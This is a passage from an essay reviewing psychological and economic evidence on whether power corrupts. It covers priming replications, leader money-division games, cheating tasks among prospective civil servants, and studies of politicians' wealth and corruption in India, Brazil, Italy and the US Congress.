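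Culture also seems to matter. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful was more strongly correlated with bold behaviour in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. Their estimate implies that the correlation is about .16 higher in China, which scores 80 on the index they used, than in the United States, which scores 40. They suggest that people in high-scoring countries are less likely to challenge those above them. If so, how boldly powerful people act depends partly on how others respond to them.

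### The letter on the forehead

A more sympathetic explanation of why power corrupts is that powerful people stop seeing things from other people's point of view. They might still mean well and harm others only through ignorance, in which case telling them about the harm could be enough to stop it.

The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2006 paper by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld. In their first experiment, 57 students recalled either having power over someone or being in someone else's power. The experimenters then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. If a student drew the E to read correctly from their own point of view, it looked backwards to anyone facing them. In the high-power group, 33% drew a backwards E, compared with 12% in the low-power group. The odds ratio was about 3.6, but this estimate was very imprecise because only about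 a dozen students drew a backwards E.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the online American results leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the samples, the odds ratio was .85, with a 95% confidence interval from .55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and this interval rules out a difference of more than about 1.8 to 1 in either direction. A small effect is still possible, but the original estimate looks far too large.

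*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) included a bigger test, in which many laboratories ran the same set of experiments. It included 2,696 students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada, and another 737 people online. Galinsky and Inesi advised on the design. The power experiment ran on a computer, so it tested the claim about perspective-taking without the drawing. The original finding failed to replicate, and *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, quotes the conclusion that there was no evidence of an effect of power on perspective-taking.

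Participants in *Many Labs 3* did the power task in random order among seven other computer tasks, which may have weakened its effect. But if other tasks can remove the effect, it is unlikely to explain much about how a government behaves. The failures to replicate also weaken the review that describes power as releasing brakes, since one of its three brakes is awareness of what other people think and feel.

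Powerful people may still understand their subordinates poorly. An older theory by the psychologist Susan Fiske, which Guinote discusses alongside approach-inhibition theory, holds that people pay attention to those who control what happens to them. An employee studies the boss's moods because they affect her, while the boss has less reason to study the employee's. The boss may therefore miss the employee's point of view even if he is able to take it.

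Some evidence fits this idea. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* separates how much power a person has from how much power the other person has over them. People with little power of their own were more inhibited, but putting the other person's needs first was linked to the other person's power. The same was true in people's relationships with their bosses. So someone who rises to the top may become less considerate simply because fewer people have power over them. Telling such a person about the harm they cause might do little good if they can ignore it without consequences.

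### Is power too hard to remember?

Lammers, Galinsky and two colleagues argued that some replications fail because a recall task works only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power may conclude that they rarely have any, and end up feeling weaker.

Four online experiments tested this. In the first, 97 Americans described having or lacking power and rated how confident they felt. Power raised confidence on average, but the effect was larger in people who found the memory easy to recall and absent in those who found it hard. In the second, 146 people imagined that their landlord wanted them out as soon as possible, and chose how quickly to leave. In the third, 100 people judged how acceptable it was to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Neither of these two experiments found an average effect of power. But among people who found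 recall easy, power increased defiance of the landlord by 1.65 points on a ten-point scale and approval of speeding by 1.34 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who found it hard, both effects tended to reverse, though not significantly.

Ease of recall might simply reflect how often people have power in real life. Participants also rated how easy the memory was to recall after answering the main questions, so their answers could have influenced that rating. The fourth experiment dealt with these problems by asking 202 people to list either two occasions or eight. Listing eight, which is harder, weakened the effect of power on confidence, as Lammers and colleagues had predicted.

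The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't support earlier reports of strong average effects. Participants in the first three experiments mostly found the task easy, with average ratings between 5 and 6 out of 7. If a typical participant remembers easily and the recall task still has no reliable effect on defiance or speeding, its average effect must be small, and those earlier reports were misleading. The samples were also small for detecting an effect that appears in some people and reverses in others. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking, so they don't show whether people with vivid memories of power would draw the E backwards. A large replication that recorded ease of recall could settle that.

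### Distance from other people

In 2013, Magee and the psychologist Pamela Smith proposed another theory, the social-distance theory of power, which starts from unequal dependence. A manager who needs an employee less than the employee needs her has less reason to seek closeness, so she feels more distant. The theory also draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant. A health minister might therefore think about waiting times, while a nurse thinks about a particular patient waiting in the corridor. The minister could mean well and still agree to things that would appal her if she saw them happen.

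In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested the link between distance and abstract thought on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned people to think about something near or far in time, space, likelihood or social distance. Participants then chose between concrete and more abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For locking a door, the concrete description might be putting a key in the lock, and the more abstract one securing the house.

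Distance in time had almost no effect (*d* = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study), and neither did distance in space (*d* = 0.04, compared with 0.55) or likelihood (*d* = 0.03). Social distance, the kind that matters most for the theory of power, made people choose *less* abstract descriptions (*d* = −0.27). But a description's abstractness was related to how pleasant it sounded, and the effect of social distance vanished once the researchers adjusted for this (*d* = 0.006, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.07). They also cite a reanalysis of earlier experiments in which the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero after correcting for publication bias.

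This is a serious problem for Magee and Smith's claim that feeling distant makes people think abstractly. The experiment did not test whether powerful people feel more distant from others, because it gave no one power, and it did not measure kindness or cruelty. Distance might make people care less without making them think more abstractly, just as most of us worry less about strangers than about friends, whatever words we use for them. The health minister may also think in averages because she reads reports full of them. If so, changing her daily paperwork would affect her thinking more than changing how close she feels to patients.

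### Minutes of power and years of it

Researchers assign primes at random, so priming experiments avoid the selection problem that *Interpersonal Power* identifies in much of the research done outside laboratories. However, many of them compare people who remember having power with people who remember lacking it, so a difference could mean that power makes people bold, that powerlessness makes them timid, or both. The first experiment by Lammers and colleagues included a group who recalled neither, and that group's confidence fell roughly in the middle. If that is typical, about half of the usual effect comes from making the other group feel weak, and someone who goes from ordinary citizen to mayor would change less than the published comparisons suggest.

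A new mayor gains contracts to award, staff who depend on her and may be afraid to disagree with her, and rivals who would like her job. A writing task that makes people feel powerful provides none of these. Someone who has just written about running a school club has nobody to exploit, so games with real payoffs are a better test of exploitation. The writing task can show whether feeling powerful makes people judge speeding more leniently, but not whether they would take a bribe if offered one in office.

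Priming experiments also end within the hour, so they cannot show whether power's effect on behaviour fades or grows over the years. Most of the effect seems to come from emotion, so it may fade if the emotion does. People get used to many pleasant things, and a mayor may feel no more powerful after five years than she did as a councillor. Alternatively, each bold act that goes unpunished could make the next one easier, so that an effect too small to detect in a laboratory becomes a habit.

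For the same reason, the failed replications should not reassure anyone about long-serving rulers. They are good evidence that spending a few minutes remembering a time when they had power does not make most people blind to others, but they provide very little evidence about someone whom nobody has contradicted for ten years.

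## Do people exploit others when given real control over them?

Some psychologists give people actual control over somebody else's pay and record how they use that control. In one of the earliest of these experiments, published in 1972, David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers remotely. Half of the students had formal powers, such as raising or cutting a worker's pay or transferring them to another job, and the other half could only use persuasion.

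MacLellan (2013) summarises the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of them (16%). They rated their workers lower than supervisors without powers did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated that worker. Only 35% wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of supervisors without powers. Having power did not raise their self-esteem.

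Offering a raise is a normal way to manage people, so using that power is not necessarily abuse. The low opinion that supervisors with powers had of their workers is more worrying. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to think that workers made an effort because they wanted to, while those with powers tended to credit an outside cause, such as pay. This mistake is easy to make, because extra effort must be the worker's choice if the supervisor has only asked politely, but a supervisor who has also offered money cannot tell whether it was. A well-meaning manager could come to look down on workers this way without wanting to take anything from them.

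MacLellan could not find a direct replication, so he attempted one, but only seven students took part. Each emailed two workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles in the next room but did not exist. Four could offer a $2 raise, deduct $2 or fire a worker. All four offered a raise, which Kipnis would have counted as using power. MacLellan counted only threats, so he reports that they hardly ever used their powers, and suggests that managers have become less willing to do so since 1972. Three of the seven students also openly doubted that the workers were real, so this attempt neither supports nor undermines the original study.

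MacLellan compares Kipnis's results with Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students randomly chosen as guards made the "prisoners" do push-ups and sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six of the planned fourteen days. But it cannot show how much of the cruelty came from having power, because there was no group of guards with less power and the students may have been acting as they thought guards should.

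### Dividing money with followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied power directly and paid people real money. In their first study, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders had either one or three followers and could choose from either three or four options.

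By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The table shows how each option changed these amounts.

| Option | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| Selfish | +50 | −60 | −20 |
| Very selfish (only with four options) | +150 | −180 | −60 |

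The selfish options took a total of 6 points from the followers for every 5 that the leader gained, so the group as a whole lost points. The students saw only numbered options, without words like "selfish".

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with European business students and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The next table shows how many leaders chose either of the selfish options. Bendahan and colleagues' figures are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for age and sex, while Giurge and colleagues' figures come from simple counts.

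| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with a fourth option were more likely to be selfish. Having more followers made a large difference in the first experiment and almost none in the second. Giurge and colleagues had only 30 to 43 leaders in each group, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their leaders also answered questions about moral dilemmas before choosing, which may have made them less selfish overall.

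Even if the number of followers does matter, it is not clear why. When a leader with three followers took the selfish option, each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have been more willing to take this option because it harmed each follower less. They compare this to a politician who steals public money, since each taxpayer loses very little but the total may be huge.

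### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

The second study by Bendahan and colleagues tested whether leaders would break a norm they had helped set. Before choosing any leaders, the experimenters asked participants which option a responsible leader should pick. About 81% said the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option. Everyone learned the result before the game began.

Of the 240 students in the final sample, 168 served as leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. In the first stage, every leader had one follower and three options. The experimenters randomly chose 72 leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. The selfish option earned the leader an extra $1 each time, and the very selfish one an extra $3.

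Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those with extra power chose a selfish option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those without it. About 52% of the first group were selfish at least half the time, compared with 20% of the second. Power made a substantial difference, but most leaders broke their own rule at least once even when they controlled the pay of just one person.

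Leaders gained followers before they gained the very selfish option, which helps to separate the two effects. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly all five times was 20% in the first stage, before they had any extra power. It rose to 25% when they gained followers, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 39% when they gained the very selfish option. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Because the leaders who gained power were slightly more selfish from the start, probably by chance, the gap between the groups in the last two stages somewhat overstates the effect of power. As in the experiment by Giurge and colleagues, the new option seems to have mattered more than the extra followers.

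### The cost of breaking a norm

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model, in which a leader weighs the money against the discomfort of breaking a norm. If *x* is how many steps the leader goes in taking money, and *n* is the most that people consider acceptable, the leader's utility is

*L* + *lx* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the leader's starting pay, *l* is the gain from each step, and *c* is the psychological cost of each step beyond the norm. Up to the norm, taking more costs the leader nothing. After that, the leader continues only if *l* is greater than *c*. The model assumes that power lowers *c*.

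Suppose the norm is the default and, as in the game, each step beyond it gives the leader 5 points and takes 6 from the followers in total. If *c*, the leader's psychological penalty per step, is 7, the first step leaves the leader 2 points worse off, so the leader stays at the norm. If power lowers *c* to 4, each step leaves the leader 1 point better off, so the leader goes as far as the rules allow. The selfish option is 10 steps from the norm and the very selfish option is 30. The very selfish option earns the leader 150 points, with a psychological penalty of 120, and takes 180 points from the followers.

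In this version of the model, leaders either obey the norm or take the maximum. Real leaders were less extreme. In the experiment by Giurge and colleagues, 73 leaders chose among four options, and 21 took the selfish option while 16 took the very selfish one. Bendahan and colleagues say the model would be more realistic if the cost rose faster the further a leader went. For example, if each of the first ten steps cost 4 points and each later step cost 6, the leader would take the selfish option rather than the very selfish one.

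Nobody measured *c*, so the assumption that power lowers it is the weakest part of the explanation. Bendahan and colleagues based it partly on Galinsky's experiment with the letter E and on Piff's studies of class, which have not replicated reliably. The results could also arise without any change in the leader. If breaking the norm felt as bad as losing 100 points, however much the leader took, a leader would refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. Giving them the fourth option would then make them look corrupted, even though it only increased the number of points they could gain.

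The model also leaves out concern for the followers. A leader who valued the followers' money as much as their own would never gain 5 points at a cost of 6 to the followers, even if no norm forbade it. The game cannot show whether a leader who begins to take money has lost this concern or has only stopped feeling ashamed.

### Does power change moral reasoning?

Giurge and colleagues looked for a change in how leaders thought. After the leaders had learned their role and options, but before they chose a payout, they read three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. One asked whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders then ranked the considerations that mattered most to their decision. Their score was the percentage of these considerations that involved general principles of justice or everyone's welfare, rather than self-interest, social approval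 or existing rules.

The average score was about 39, and leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one. That is roughly half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a role held for a few minutes. Having more options made no significant difference. The lower scores with more followers are some evidence that power can affect how people think about matters outside their power, which would be hard to explain by opportunity alone.

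But the change in reasoning had little connection to behaviour. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way but were no more selfish. Those with more options were more selfish, but their reasoning was much the same. Giurge and colleagues also report that having more followers indirectly increased selfishness by making leaders' reasoning less principled. They call this evidence only suggestive, and the effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Their selfishness scale also ranked the equal split as more selfish than the default, although the equal split gave the leader less money. In the sessions where the experimenters recorded group size, leaders with more followers also tended to be in larger groups, so the moral reasoning result needs replication.

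### Who resists?

In the second study by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. But gaining power increased selfish behaviour about as much in honest leaders as in dishonest ones. This suggests that power does more than give people the chance to do what they already wanted, since good people should otherwise be able to resist it.

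Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices than other leaders at the start and mostly still did at the end, though power made them more selfish too. Honesty correlated at −.30 with the number of selfish choices in the first stage and −.22 in the final stage. Because only 72 leaders gained power, honesty could have given some protection against its effects that the study was too small to detect.

*Does power corrupt or enable? (2012)* reports a more hopeful result for people with a strong moral identity, meaning that being a moral person is central to how they see themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, these people acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, and seemed to become more alert to moral issues. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and seemed to become less alert to moral issues. MacLellan describes a similar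 2001 experiment in which people divided work between themselves and absent partners. Those who generally focused on what they could get out of relationships left more work to their partners, while those who focused on other people's needs took on more themselves.

These studies conflict with the honesty result, perhaps because caring about being moral is different from being honest. The type of power may also matter, since the moral identity research was about feeling powerful, which is only loosely related to having control over others. People who feel powerful in a laboratory may want to live up to their ideals, but someone who can take an extra $3 in each round has a reason to set them aside.

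Culture may also affect how people use power. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies, with 447 people in total, and a meta-analysis. The studies covered attitudes to corruption, abuse of discretion and taking bribes, and one compared people in Britain and China. Power was associated with more corruption in individualist people and cultures, but with less in collectivist ones. If this is right, people's beliefs about what power is for affect how they use it. However, the studies averaged only about 112 people each, which is few for showing that an effect reverses between groups. The results also don't show that officials in collectivist countries are honest, since real officials may take bribes to meet obligations to their families or superiors.

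Bendahan and colleagues found that testosterone mattered more than honesty. They measured testosterone in the leaders' saliva before the game. Power increased selfish behaviour in leaders with low testosterone, but the increase was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. They adjusted for sex because the men had, on average, over five times as much testosterone as the women. The result still depends on comparing small groups of leaders, and some related trait could be responsible because the experimenters did not change anyone's testosterone.

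In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, Mead, Baumeister and colleagues studied 192 people. They told some that they would be the boss of a group task and decide how to share out the rewards, and told others that everyone would have equal control. Among people with high testosterone, expecting to be the boss increased entitlement and stated willingness to misuse power. Neither increased among people with low testosterone.

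The evidence that testosterone changed the effect of power was weak, though. The effect narrowly missed significance for entitlement (*p* = .091) and just reached it for willingness to misuse power (*p* = .039). The group task never took place, so nobody had a chance to misuse power. Mead and colleagues also compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex. Bendahan and colleagues had rejected this method because it treats a woman with high testosterone for a woman as equivalent to a man with high testosterone for a man. The two studies point in the same direction, but the second is not a replication of the first.

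### Lying from a lack of power

Having little power can also make people behave worse. Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, asked 230 executives in China to imagine reporting on five business deals, of which they had completed only two. About a third claimed to have completed more. The odds of this lie were about two-thirds higher for each point lower that executives rated their own power at work on a six-point scale.

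In an experiment, 164 doctoral students imagined having either plenty of funding, data and laboratory space (high power) or too little (low power). They then imagined planning to submit a paper to a journal in two weeks, and decided how to list it in a progress report. In the low-power group, 43% listed it as already under review, compared with 28% of the high-power group. In two further experiments, employees with less power also lied more about their achievements.

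Li and colleagues think people with little power feel undervalued and exaggerate their achievements to make up for it. An exercise that boosted people's self-worth weakened the effect, as this explanation predicts. But a student who is running out of funding may exaggerate because they have more to gain from an impressive report. All four studies also used imagined situations, so nobody had to lie to a real employer or department.

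These results are compatible with the experiments with payouts. They suggest that what tempts people depends on what they lack and what they can get. For example, a minister has little need to invent a publication, and a junior employee has no budget to steal from. Power would therefore appear to make people more honest in a study that measured only boasting, and less honest in one that measured only taking money.

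### Changed motives or more opportunity?

Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random, so their results cannot come from bad people seeking power. No rival forced the leaders to be selfish, either. The remaining explanations for why power corrupts are that power changed what the leaders wanted or that it let them act on what they already wanted.

The evidence mostly favours the second. Selfishness rose most when a more profitable option became available, and leaders' earlier behaviour still predicted their choices well. Leaders who, in a separate game, had kept money their partner trusted them to share made more selfish choices in both the first stage (a correlation of .38) and the last (.33). The number of selfish choices in the first stage correlated at .79 with the number in the last, so although power made leaders more selfish on average, their order from least to most selfish mostly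 stayed the same.

The leaders' endorsement of the norm is also weak evidence of good intentions. They gave up no money by saying that a responsible leader should choose the default, and they didn't promise to choose it themselves. Many of them probably wanted the money from the start and named the fair option because it was the obvious answer. Studying someone who had secretly given up money for years would better test whether power can destroy an altruistic motive.

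Bendahan and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two explanations. A leader would keep making the same decision about the same follower, with the same options, while gaining followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, a new opportunity in that relationship could not be the reason. Removing the extra power would then show whether the change lasted. The results on moral reasoning hint that power over some people might affect how a leader thinks about others, but no leader in either version of the game faced an unchanged choice after gaining power elsewhere.

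People given the opportunity to exploit others can still do a great deal of damage. The leaders could take less than $20 from any one follower, faced no risk of punishment, and had less than a day to get used to their position. Elected politicians can take far more, but they face voters and courts, and have usually spent years trying to win office.

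## Do people in office change, or do the wrong people seek it?

Nobody assigns mayors or ministers at random, so economists who study real officials need other ways to separate selection from the effects of office. Some test people who hope to work in government before they get a job there. Others compare candidates who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost, or follow the same officials as their powers change.

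### Who wants to work for the government?

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Higher numbers earned more money. Nobody could prove that a student had lied about a particular roll, but honest totals average 147 points and reach 173 only about 1% of the time. About 34% of the students reported at least 173.

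Students who reported higher dice totals were more likely to want a government job, by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation. So were students who kept more of a 50-rupee gift when they could share it with a charity. To check whether the dice task predicted behavior at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance on surprise visits over two years. Attendance was 3 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the dice total, though this result was only borderline significant.

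In Denmark, which regularly ranks as one of the world's least corrupt countries, the pattern is reversed. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students silently guessed a die roll, saw the result, and then reported their guess, earning money if it matched. An honest student is right one time in six, so the researchers estimated how often each student cheated as

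6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

where *Y* is the number of correct guesses reported. A student who reported 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, and the others 46%. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

A simple model by Hanna and Wang helps to explain why the two countries differ. A student prefers government work when

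*k* + *g* > *f*

where *k* is the government salary, *f* is what the student could earn privately, and *g* is the value of everything else the government job offers, including the satisfaction of serving the public and any income from corruption. Where bribes are common, *g* is larger for people who are willing to take them. In Denmark there is little corrupt income to be had, and new graduates earn about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month less in government than in business, so the job appeals mainly to people who care about the work.

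Barfort and colleagues found some support for this. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were keener on public service, while those who prioritised pay cheated more and were less keen on it. These two measures accounted for 30% of the gap in cheating. When the researchers asked students to imagine that private jobs paid 20,000 kroner more, those who still chose government cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose business. The gap shrank as the imagined government salary rose, and it reversed once government paid at least 10,000 kroner more than business.

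The students chose between hypothetical salaries, and the experiment did not vary how corrupt they thought government was, so it supports the explanation about pay better than the one about bribes. Both studies also concern ordinary civil service careers, which may attract different people from those who want to run a country. But the studies are good evidence against the idea that government work always attracts dishonest people.

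### Do narcissists and psychopaths rise to the top?

People who become leaders may also differ in personality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, and people with psychopathic traits tend to be callous and impulsive. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Emily Grijalva and colleagues, found a correlation of about .16 between narcissism and becoming a leader or being seen as one. If we pick two people at random, the more narcissistic one will be the more likely leader about 55% of the time. Narcissists' tendency to be outgoing largely explained the link. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues, found a correlation of about .07 for psychopathic traits, which means the person with stronger traits will be the more likely leader in about 52% of pairs.

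These averages do not support the popular belief that most leaders are psychopaths. However, small differences in the average can produce larger ones at the extremes, and a contest with several rounds may favour the same trait each time. Most of the research concerns students and managers, and very few dictators have been tested.

In *Corruptible* (2021), the political scientist Brian Klaas argues that power does change people, but that we pay too little attention to who seeks it and to the systems that attract or reward them. One of his examples is police recruitment. A force that advertises with armoured vehicles and guns will attract different applicants from one that advertises community work, as New Zealand's police did.

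Klaas also warns that powerful people can look worse than they are. Some have to choose between harmful options, and many have more opportunities to do wrong and face closer scrutiny than the rest of us. His argument fits the contrast between India and Denmark, where the terms of the job seem to affect who wants it. But we can't tell from it how much misconduct in office comes from bad recruits, because a poorly designed system can both attract dishonest people and tempt honest ones.

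### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Candidates who win an election by a few hundred votes should, on average, have similar abilities, backgrounds and ambitions to those who lose by a few hundred. If the winners' behaviour or wealth later diverges from the losers', office is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in outcomes at the point where a candidate goes from losing to winning.

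*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares how the declared wealth of winners and runners-up changed from one election to the next in Indian state politics, where candidates must publish what they own. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, including in close races. Over a five-year term, a gap of 4 points would leave a winner roughly 20% richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount.

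Official salaries were too low to explain most of this gap, which was wider in more corrupt states. Ministers gained more than other winners. This could be because parties promote their most able people, so Fisman and colleagues compared ministers with former ministers who had kept their seats but lost their posts when their party lost power. The current ministers' wealth still grew over 6 percentage points a year faster.

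First-time winners gained no more than runners-up, while the gap for incumbents was more than 12 points a year. This could mean that politicians become more corrupt with experience. But incumbents may also have better contacts and more influence, and those who failed to profit from their first term may have been less able to pay for another campaign.

The study covers only people who ran again, because nobody else had to file a second declaration. It would overstate the gap if runners-up who did well in business gave up politics, and understate it if the most corrupt winners retired or hid their money. The comparison also cannot show whether politicians are worse than other people, since the runners-up wanted office too and may have been just as willing to profit from it.

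Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, followed senior Indian officials with fixed salaries as they changed posts. After a transfer to a ministry with influence over important policies, the value of an official's assets grew about 10% a year faster. Because the study compares the same people in different posts, fixed differences in honesty between officials cannot explain the faster growth. But officials who already wanted money may have lobbied for these posts. A rapid gain after a transfer also looks more like the result of a new opportunity than of a gradual moral decline.

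### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) applied the same design to more than 10,000 mayoral elections in Brazil. On average, the wealth of both winners and runners-up grew 11% to 12% a year, so there was little sign that office made mayors richer. But in towns with weak oversight and poor administration, the wealth of mayors grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than that of runners-up. In towns without a local radio news station, the gap was 6 to 8 points. Where institutions were strong or there was a local station, winning brought no extra wealth, or even reduced it.

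Mayors in well-supervised towns were similar to mayors elsewhere in age, education and other recorded characteristics, so Bastos argues that the difference does not come from voters choosing better people. But honesty was not recorded, and the towns differ in many ways besides oversight. Candidates also report their own wealth, and mayors in towns with a radio station have more reason to hide new wealth. The electoral authorities can check the declarations against tax records, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

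Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, found that future leaders of the US Congress traded shares about as well as similar colleagues before their promotion. Afterwards, they outperformed those colleagues by 47 percentage points a year. Their returns were higher when their party controlled the chamber, and they tended to sell shares before regulators acted against a company. Their advantage appeared only after promotion, so the most natural explanation is that they used the information and influence of their new posts.

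The 47-point figure is probably imprecise. According to Fortune (2025), it comes from just 20 leaders who traded both before and after promotion between 1995 and 2021, so a few very profitable trades could have a large effect on it. Other members of Congress do not seem to do as well. In *Capital in the Capitol*, Chen and Sacerdote (2026) found that legislators' portfolios have at best matched the market since the STOCK Act, a 2012 law on disclosing trades. The two results are compatible because, as Wei and Zhou stress in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), the gains are concentrated in a very small group of leaders.

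Politicians' disclosures can also mislead researchers. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* finds that, between 2013 and 2023, legislators disproportionately disclosed their less profitable trades around elections. Some broke the law by delaying reports until after the election. If politicians in other countries do the same, studies that rely on declarations will underestimate their gains around elections, when the public is paying most attention.

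### Does more time in office make people worse?

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) studied how Italian mayors awarded contracts for public works such as roads and schools. It compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer. An extra term reduced the number of firms bidding for each contract by about 11%. Firms also offered smaller discounts, which added around €3,400 to the price of a typical €540,000 project. Local firms won more often, and the largest share of contracts going to any one firm rose by about a quarter.

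Towns with close races are similar, but mayors who have won before may still differ from newcomers as people, so Coviello and Gagliarducci also used a reform of March 1993. It limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had already begun, so mayors who first took office just before the reform could serve one more term than those who took office just after it. Comparing these two groups gave similar results.

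Projects under more experienced mayors suffered longer delays, and the cost of standardised goods and services rose too, which suggests that these mayors weren't simply paying extra for better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors and contractors gradually learn to collude. They had no direct evidence of bribes, but they found that new mayors were more likely to replace the official who ran the auctions, which could break up existing arrangements.

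This is some of the best evidence that behaviour gets worse with time in power, but the effect on price is only about 0.6% of a project's cost. The effect could also occur without any change in what mayors want. A mayor who was willing to favour friends from the first day may need several years to find contractors he can trust. A well-meaning mayor may come to rely on a familiar firm and stop looking for a cheaper one.

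Change is hard to measure by comparing people with different lengths of service. In Hanna and Wang's study, nurses who had worked longer for the government reported higher dice totals. Government service may have made some nurses less honest, or honest nurses may have been more likely to leave it. Nurses who had spent longer at their current health centre reported lower totals, perhaps because dishonest nurses were better at getting transfers.

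### What happens when voters can no longer punish a mayor?

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so first-term mayors face another election and most second-term mayors do not. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used this difference to test whether the prospect of re-election restrains corruption. The government had chosen towns by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. From the reports on 496 towns, Ferraz and Finan calculated the share of audited funds lost to fraud, theft and inflated invoices, which was 27% lower under first-term mayors. On average, second-term mayors stole about $55,000 more.

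The model behind the study shows how this could happen without anyone becoming less honest. A corrupt mayor in his first term can steal now and lose the next election, or behave well and wait. He waits if

*r* ≤ *δ*(*µ* + *E*)

where *r* is what he could steal now, *µ* is what he expects to be able to steal in a second term, *E* is the value he places on holding office, and *δ* is a number below one that reflects how much less he values future gains. If *µ* + *E* is worth $100,000 to him and *δ* is 0.8, he will turn down anything up to $80,000.

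Suppose that 50 of every 100 new mayors are corrupt, and that 30 of them wait until their second term to steal. The other 20 steal in their first term, and voters throw them out. The 50 honest mayors and the 30 corrupt ones who waited win a second term, and all 30 now steal. The rate of theft rises from 20% to 37.5%. Office would seem to have corrupted those 30 mayors, but the election raised the share of honest mayors from 50% to 62.5%.

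Ferraz and Finan also tested whether second-term mayors stole more because they were better politicians or because they had learned how to steal. To account for political skill, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. To account for learning, they compared mayors with equal political experience. Second-term mayors stole more in both comparisons. First- and second-term mayors differed little in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, which would be surprising if mayors simply became more corrupt with practice. Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot rule out some learning.

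The Italian results complicate this account. Coviello and Gagliarducci found that mayors who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders than mayors who could. These mayors may still have had voters to please, since 46% later won another position in the same local government, often as a councillor. In Brazil, only 12% of second-term mayors returned to the job at the next opportunity, and 9% ran for higher office. Politicians' behaviour seems to depend on whether they have a political career to protect, and a term limit doesn't always end that career.

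Penalties outside elections, such as prosecution or a damaged reputation, can also restrain politicians. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found 8% less corruption in Brazilian towns that auditors had visited before than in towns they were visiting for the first time. An audit also made legal action 20% more likely. Using a statistical model, they attributed 94% of the fall in corruption to fear of these penalties and very little to better selection of mayors.

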